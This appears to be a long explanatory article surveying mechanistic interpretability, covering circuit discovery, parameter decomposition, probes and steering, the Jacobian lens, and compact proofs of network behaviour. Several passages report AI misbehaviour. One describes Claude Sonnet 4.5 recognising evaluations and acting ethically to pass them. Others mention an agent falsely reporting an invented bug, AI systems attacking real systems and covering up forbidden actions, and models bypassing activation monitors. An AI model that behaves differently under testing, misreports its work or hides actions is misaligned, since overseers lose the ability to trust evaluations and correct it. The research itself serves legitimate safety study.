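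The methods worked well for finding the parts that directly produce the answer. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues patched these 45 parts from one question into another, they recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

The correct letter heads attend from the last position to the right letter and copy it. Other heads bring information about the right answer's text to the last position. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the correct letter heads use this information to look for the "Nth item in a list". They could reduce the relevant part of the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, so the information involved seemed simple.

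They then changed the prompts to check what those three dimensions represent. Removing the introduction or changing the separators between the answers made no significant difference. But when the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The three dimensions therefore represent both a place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D.

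Ordinary tools can find important parts in a large model, although explaining them was harder. The circuit also covers only a small part of what Chinchilla does. Lieberum and colleagues chose six topics on which the model did especially well, did not study how it knows the right answer, and did not verify all of the earlier connections in the circuit.

### Training a model to have simple circuits

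Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers, compares the resulting circuits with Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each (the individual numbers that a head computes). For tasks of roughly similar complexity, the sparse models' circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand one fully in a day's work.

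The OpenAI team also used a stricter ablation that averages over all the training text instead of over similar sentences, so a circuit has to supply more of the information itself.

However, these circuits still explain only chosen tasks, not a whole model. The post concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the ablation test is weaker than full causal scrubbing. It adds that every existing method scores zero on the most demanding tests researchers can devise.

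These circuits also come from models that OpenAI trained specially, and an ordinary model may do the same task differently. Even GPT-2 and Pythia seem to handle IOI differently, so a sparse model's circuit is at most a hypothesis about an ordinary one. Researchers could train "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations on a narrow set of prompts. They could then change a value in the sparse model, translate the change, and see whether the ordinary model responds as predicted. The post's author guesses that the approach will extend to existing models but does not expect it to scale to the largest ones. The hope is that an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

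A commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible, because models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not help either, because a hidden structure elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about less certain arguments, but self-repair and heads that work against the right answer had made those difficult in practice too. This objection is serious for any account that a person must know in full, but weaker for one that people can search by computer, provided that its parts fit together.

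### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition tries to find parts that fit together in a model that nobody trained to be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into many simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights. Transcoder features work similarly, but they belong to a replacement model that has its own errors.

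The training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces matter at a time. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. Ablating the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training uses random ones and searches for those that change the output most.

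Without this strict requirement, a useless decomposition could pass. One could make a separate component for every training prompt that gives the model's output on that prompt alone. Each prompt would get the right output with all the other components switched off, but the components would amount to a lookup table. The strict requirement rules this out because partly switching on some of the supposedly irrelevant components would spoil the output.

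The same requirement is meant to let researchers add explanations together. Suppose one set of pieces, A, explains the output on one prompt, and another set, B, explains it on a second prompt. If the unneeded pieces are harmless in any combination, A and B together should give the right output on both prompts. Researchers could then merge explanations one by one until they covered the whole model. A mathematician who commented on the OpenAI post asked about the opposite case, in which every small set of inputs has a valid explanation but no single explanation covers them all.

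Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of these, leaving out the embedding and output matrices. This gave 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position. When they repeated the analysis with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The stable count is encouraging, since the number of parts in an explanation should depend on the model and not on a researcher's setting.

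The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces partly ablated at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded pieces fully ablated | 2.94 | 11.8% |

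The short account, with about 205 pieces per position, has a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the short account misses much of what the model learned after that.

The pieces are also only partly robust to the most damaging ablations. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of unneeded pieces to ablate, the ablated model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, because a thorough search can exploit meaningless noise. But they don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations to add up, so they haven't yet shown that their own explanations do.

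### One prediction, 150 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found 150 pieces that matter for this prediction, some of which carry information about gender forward from "princess". With only these pieces active, the probability rises to 1.000, well above the full model's. Partly restoring the other pieces in the most damaging way lowers the probability to 0.443.

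Smaller circuits can be misleading. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. An ordinary search, which only requires a circuit to give the right answer when everything else is off, found one with just 14 pieces. That circuit failed completely when Bushnaq and colleagues restored other pieces in the most damaging way. A search that allowed for such changes found a much larger circuit, including attention pieces in layer 1. Removing those pieces from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, but removing them from the larger circuit with everything else off left it at about 1. The ordinary test would therefore have classed them as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects much of the existing work on circuits.

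They also tried to edit the model by changing what one piece writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disruption elsewhere. They had also chosen the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not explained the whole model. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone. They studied only a few behaviours and traced the graphs by hand.

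### Where does one circuit end?

Adding up circuits also assumes that we can tell them apart. An answer in the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* cites the ACDC paper for the view that circuits are generally not crisp, and evidence from language models supports this. Llama uses many of the same neurons for plain addition and for questions about months, and GPT-2 Medium uses most of the same important heads for the IOI and colour tasks. If we count shared parts once for each behaviour, the circuits add up to more than the model, but counting them only once means deciding which circuit they belong to.

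Some parts seem to belong to every circuit. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens. The model needs each piece at more than 96% of positions. Both also appear in the circuit for closing brackets, a behaviour that requires them but to which they are hardly specific. Dividing the model by heads would not isolate the pair either, because it works across several heads.

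We can't use an exact sum to determine where one circuit ends and another begins. Liu and colleagues' theorem holds for every way of sorting the paths into groups, so an arbitrary set of circuits adds up just as well as a sensible one.

Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that the model tends to need at the same time. A setting controls whether this produces many simple groups or fewer complex ones, and they did not tune it carefully. The method also compares pieces only at the same position in the text. The parts of an induction head may work at different positions, one where a word first occurs and the other where it occurs again, so the method could split a single mechanism into two groups.

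## Can claims about a whole model be supported without its circuits?

Nobody has yet combined a language model's circuits into an explanation of the whole model, and some researchers doubt that anyone needs to. They study what a model represents, or what its answers depend on, without tracing how each part contributes.

### Three levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we should explain any information-processing system at three levels. The table applies these levels to Marr's own example, a cash register, and to the small transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm.

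| Level | Question | Cash register | Transformer for modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The total price | The remainder after division by 113 |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the numbers, and what steps does it take? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Angles on several circles, which it adds |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Attention heads and neurons |

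Knowing what a system computes doesn't settle how it computes it. A cash register and a child counting on fingers can reach the same total by different steps. We know what GPT-J computes when it adds two numbers, but researchers still disagree about how. Studying only the parts also leaves questions open, which is why Marr compared studying vision through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

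Researchers use circuit analysis to try to connect the lower two levels. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network rather than the system around it, refer to things that exist in the network, give the causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. A statement can be true and useful without meeting all four. For example, a safety researcher may need to know that a model recognises when someone is testing it, even if the causal steps are missing.

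### A microprocessor with missing transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games still ran.

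Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. For some of these, removal stopped only Donkey Kong. These transistors help with simple operations, such as adding two bits, and no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The game is a program in memory, and it happened to need an operation that the other two didn't need during the test. Someone who had only the removal results might wrongly call these Donkey Kong transistors.

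Such a transistor has a perfect specificity of 1 for Donkey Kong under Barez and colleagues' formula, with the other games as controls. Neuroscientists make a related mistake when they infer a mental function from activity in a brain region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this "reverse inference" as a central problem in brain imaging, because brain systems don't each serve a single function.

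Ablation can therefore show that a behaviour needs a part without showing what the part does. But a microprocessor is an imperfect comparison for a neural network. It runs whatever program it receives, so we shouldn't expect any transistor to be specific to one game. In a neural network, training stores knowledge in the weights, and some parts seem to represent particular things, such as the "Texas" features in Claude. The comparison fits attention heads better, since many of them do the same job on different tasks.

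Circuit researchers can also replace parts of a model to test a specific prediction, which Jonas and Kording's removals did not do. For example, they replaced Claude's "Texas" features with "California" ones to test the prediction that it would answer "Sacramento".

In one respect, the study tested the methods it criticises on an easier case than a language model. Engineers built the chip from registers, adders and other modules, so a clear description existed for the methods to find. Nobody designed the internal structure of a language model, and it may have no description as clear.

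### Probes and steering

Probes need no circuit. In its simplest form, a probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation vector. Training chooses w and b so that the score separates, for instance, true statements from false ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information on inputs like those tested, but not where it came from or whether the network uses it.

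*Representation Engineering* (2023) adds an intervention. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as instructions to answer honestly or dishonestly, and record the differences between the activations. They find the direction v along which these differences vary most, then steer the model by adding a multiple of it:

h(new) = h + αv

If a positive α makes the answers more honest and a negative one makes them less so, the direction affects honesty rather than merely correlating with it. The paper also proposes suppressing the direction to see whether the behaviour disappears, and restoring it to see whether the behaviour returns. Passing all these tests wouldn't show what normally activates the direction or how later layers respond to it.

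Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how useful this partial knowledge can be. The model unexpectedly showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

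This is good evidence that the 0% rate partly reflected Claude's awareness of the tests, so researchers could discover that the original result was misleading without finding a circuit. It doesn't show that the rate outside tests is 8%, because the steering removed only part of the awareness and may have changed other things too. It also doesn't explain how Claude recognises a test.

### The Jacobian lens

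Researchers using probes or steering have to choose a concept first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a method that covers every token in the vocabulary at once. For each layer ℓ, the Jacobian lens is the matrix

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives J(ℓ). To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's own final steps, which turn the result into a ranked list of tokens. Because an activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to one prompt, they use the average to find its general tendency to make the model say that word, now or later.

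For example, when the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can swap one concept for another. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

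The "spider" direction might work only because it already contains some information about the answer "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They also built concept representations without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each one into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in one experiment and roughly 10–15% in the other. The table shows how often swapping each part in Sonnet 4.5 had the intended effect.

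| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the five likeliest answers when the model named its choice | Predicted answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part that lens directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The first column is less surprising than it looks, because the lens directions are defined as those that tend to affect the model's output. The second column is stronger evidence, because nothing in that definition implies that swapping one animal for another would change "8" to "6".

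Some tasks hardly depended on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have had other information about the language that the swap didn't change.

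In a broader test, they ablated the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

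The researchers then used their account to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to talk about, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruptions. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections at interruptions, then tested it on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked the model for a reflection. Ablating 176 directions for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second set of tests, a similar ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

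Together, these experiments support the general claim that concepts in a form the model could put into words carry much of the multi-step reasoning in Claude models. This claim covers many behaviours, which no single circuit does, but it doesn't explain how the model carries out the steps. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. It doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 17, which is the kind of question researchers tried to answer in the studies of addition.

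The lens also misses a great deal. Its strongest directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and it finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers. It can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add very noisy gradients to the average. An improved version groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

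Because of these gaps, we learn more from finding a concept than from failing to find one. If "spider" appears and swapping it changes the answer as predicted, the model was probably using it. But the model may be deceiving someone even when nothing about deception appears, because the lens can't detect every route. The researchers don't claim that monitoring these directions would catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them.

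### Whether a full explanation is possible

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think a large model is unlikely to have an explanation that is both accurate and short enough to grasp. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases.

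Evidence from circuits partly supports claims about a whole model. Published circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but, under mean ablation, fewer than half of its mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues' short account of a small language model lost much of what the model had learned late in training.

The argument from size is weaker. Much of a large model may consist of stored facts, and one can explain briefly how it looks up a capital city without listing every capital. This wouldn't work for a model whose rules were as numerous and irregular as its facts, and nobody yet knows whether language models are like that. Adolfi and colleagues' complexity results don't settle this, because they concern how hard it is to find circuits, not whether a useful explanation exists.

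Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. They compare it to meteorology, which doesn't trace individual molecules. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that studying parts in isolation offers little insight. This is weak evidence because the remaining layers can compensate for the missing ones, an effect called self-repair. Their point about unusual cases also applies to their method, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does. Such a direction may still be good enough to control a model, but only tests on unusual cases could show that.

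In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks but concedes that it might not be possible. Gao sees it as a large bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeds.

### Whether it would come in time

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. In a December 2025 post, the team writes that near-complete explanations still seem far out of reach, though it can't rule out success with more time and investment. It points out that interpretability's useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding.

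Their experience with sparse autoencoders helped persuade them. They spent much of 2024 on the method, often judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder could copy activations with few active features, but they couldn't say what a given improvement in that score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

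The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be real evidence of progress towards safer AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. Its main example is the work on Sonnet 4.5's test awareness. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods.

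Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

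Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems, so researchers need ways to monitor its activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons don't imply that full decomposition would fail. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Even if he was right, it would come too late for a team that needs answers in 18 months.

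Gao gives two arguments in reply to the case for practical work. First, different explanations can predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger. Second, future systems will probably differ greatly from present ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

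Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can test whether a model keeps its performance when its activations are replaced with ones simulated from an explanation, or whether a circuit passes causal scrubbing, and current methods could improve a lot on both tests. But a better score alone wouldn't answer the DeepMind team's objection, because the team wants to know what an improvement makes possible.

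A reader of Gao's post gave another reason to continue. Training a model against a signal from its internals encourages it to hide whatever set off the signal, whereas a fuller understanding might let developers find and correct the cause. A critic of the DeepMind post objected to the planning itself, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

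Full decomposition, which has been criticised as too slow, may be getting faster. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at scale, and thinks the outlook is far better than the field had feared. If agents can go beyond the single neurons they described for Tigges and colleagues, the objection about time will be much weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would remain, because faster work doesn't make an explanation shorter.

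## Can an explanation of a network be proved?

Experiments on a sample of inputs can't rule out failures on untested inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using explanations of a network to prove how well it performs. If researchers understand how a network works, proving how well it performs should take less computation than trying every input.

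Such a proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is an argument that, for any network M with the same architecture,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M over all inputs

Running C on a particular network then gives a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues judge the explanation behind C by the length of the proof, measured as the computation C needs, and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy. Two extreme proofs need no explanation. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but its bound is useless, or "vacuous". Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof.

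### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. From the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

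There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The proof can avoid checking them all because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and the other two are 12 and 31. Suppose the network outputs 50 when the other two are both 12 and also when they are both 31, so they don't outweigh 50 in either case. The combined effect of one 12 and one 31 is halfway between those two cases, so they can't outweigh 50 either. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst possible order for them.

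Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises with a number's size, whatever the last number is. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | About 2 million | 70.2% |
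| The same, without one algebraic trick | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row addresses a common reason that proofs give weaker bounds than they could. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Grouping the terms that depend on y avoids this. Since the trick doubles the bound, a weak bound may be due to a clumsy proof rather than the explanation.

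The bounds also depend on the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple size pattern more closely.

### How small errors add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, in which every unexplained part takes the most harmful value possible.

In an invented example, a network has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the logit difference by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1. In the worst case, they all go in the same direction, and the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't guarantee that any answer is correct, because it has to allow for the worst case.

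Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that together determine attention. The simplifications were accurate, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound vacuous. Multiplying the matrices out would have solved the problem, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel.

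Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for how the worst-case error ε grows from layer to layer:

ε(ℓ) = K × ε(ℓ−1) + new error in layer ℓ

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the total error can reach 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten.

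Another obstacle is that someone must write a proof by hand for each network and task. To reduce this work, the paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features for many layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but only a vacuous one for the whole model.

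Some of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer, the crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one trained without it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discussed a related difficulty. A network may store features in directions that are nearly at right angles, but proving how close they are to right angles requires comparing every pair, and 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. A faster proof would probably need the features to be arranged in some systematic way. Gross had not yet found an obstacle that seemed fundamental.

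### Three accounts of group multiplication

Compact proofs can also help to compare rival explanations. Three teams studied small networks that learn to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of the same objects, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. The shuffles of a set of objects form a mathematical group, and combining them is the group's multiplication. The teams mostly used five objects, which have 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles, but three objects are enough to explain the dispute.

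If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six shuffles is a rotation or a reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix can represent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns both shuffles into matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer, the network then applies the reverse shuffle and adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The sum is 2 for the right answer, because every object is back where it started, and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this method. In a network trained on five objects, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits.

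*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. It found that neurons respond to sets of shuffles called cosets. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the object in place 1 to place 3. When a neuron is active, the combined shuffle is not in that neuron's coset, and the network favours answers outside it.

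This invented example shows how such neurons could find the answer. The first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. For every possible start and end, one neuron computes

max(0, place from which the second shuffle reaches the end − place to which the first shuffle takes the start)

If the combined shuffle moves that start to that end, the two places are the same and the neuron is inactive. Here three neurons are active: 2→2 with a value of 2, and 1→2 and 2→3 with a value of 1 each. Each active neuron subtracts its value from the score of every answer that includes its move.

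| Possible answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1→1, 2→2, 3→3 | 2 |
| 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | 1 |
| 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 | 1 |
| 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 2 |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 (right) | 0 |

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices matter because they move a fixed set of points onto one another, as rotations and reflections move the triangle's corners. The network needs neurons for every pair of points, and all these neurons must use the same values for the points, as in the example. An answer's score then depends only on how it differs from the right answer. If an idealised network of this kind gets one pair of shuffles right, it must get every pair right.

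Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof. They build the idealised network, then calculate the right answer's lead in it and the maximum amount by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this maximum, the real network must be right. They tried this on 100 networks trained on five objects, and built a similar proof from the coset account.

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
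|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The bounds averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where the proof failed did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs, and others used inconsistent values for the points. The average bound was 91.7% in the 55 networks without these faults. Wu and colleagues therefore learned from the failed proofs where their explanation was wrong.

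The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for both accounts. They also concede that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Interventions had not settled the matter either. Stander and colleagues had replaced the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zeros, with one that makes them positive. The networks' average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, because ReLU sets to zero some neurons that should be active. In the example, the neuron for 3→3 outputs zero because 2 − 3 is negative, although the combined shuffle doesn't include that move. However, Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe.

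Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size, an earlier puzzle that played no part in the proofs. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers have tried to prove that a circuit matches the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that, within that range, the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

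The guarantee covers some chosen images and every slight change to their pixels. The networks were small image classifiers, and the parts were neurons or filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across an image). The table compares the circuits with ones found by an ordinary search that checks only sample inputs.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that stay within the tolerance | Average parts, ordinary and guaranteed | Search time, ordinary and guaranteed |
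|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 seconds |

All the guaranteed circuits stay within the tolerance because the search keeps only circuits that pass verification. They are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones but take thousands of times as long to find.

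Hadad and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for ablation. The circuit's output must stay close to the network's for all values the removed parts could take over a range of inputs. This addresses the objection that a faithfulness score depends on the replacement values. Of the circuits they found with ordinary zero or mean ablation, only 33% to 63% met this standard, depending on the dataset.

Guarantees for language models are much narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, but only on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The model has a modified attention function and no layer normalisation, which makes proofs easier. The study repeatedly found small circuits that were almost exact but failed on some prompts outside the data used to find them. An exact circuit for choosing the right type of bracket had to keep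 all 144 attention heads.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that many circuits rely on. For GPT-2, they prove limits on how far these can differ from the layers they replace, over a region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. The possible error grows in later layers. Training an autoencoder to keep this error small reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction 21% of the time. The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time. They can't yet be combined across layers, because the possible outputs of one layer extend beyond the region verified for the next.

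### What a proof about outputs leaves open

A proof that a circuit always gives the network's answer doesn't show that the network works that way. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output combines six nodes by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR 0

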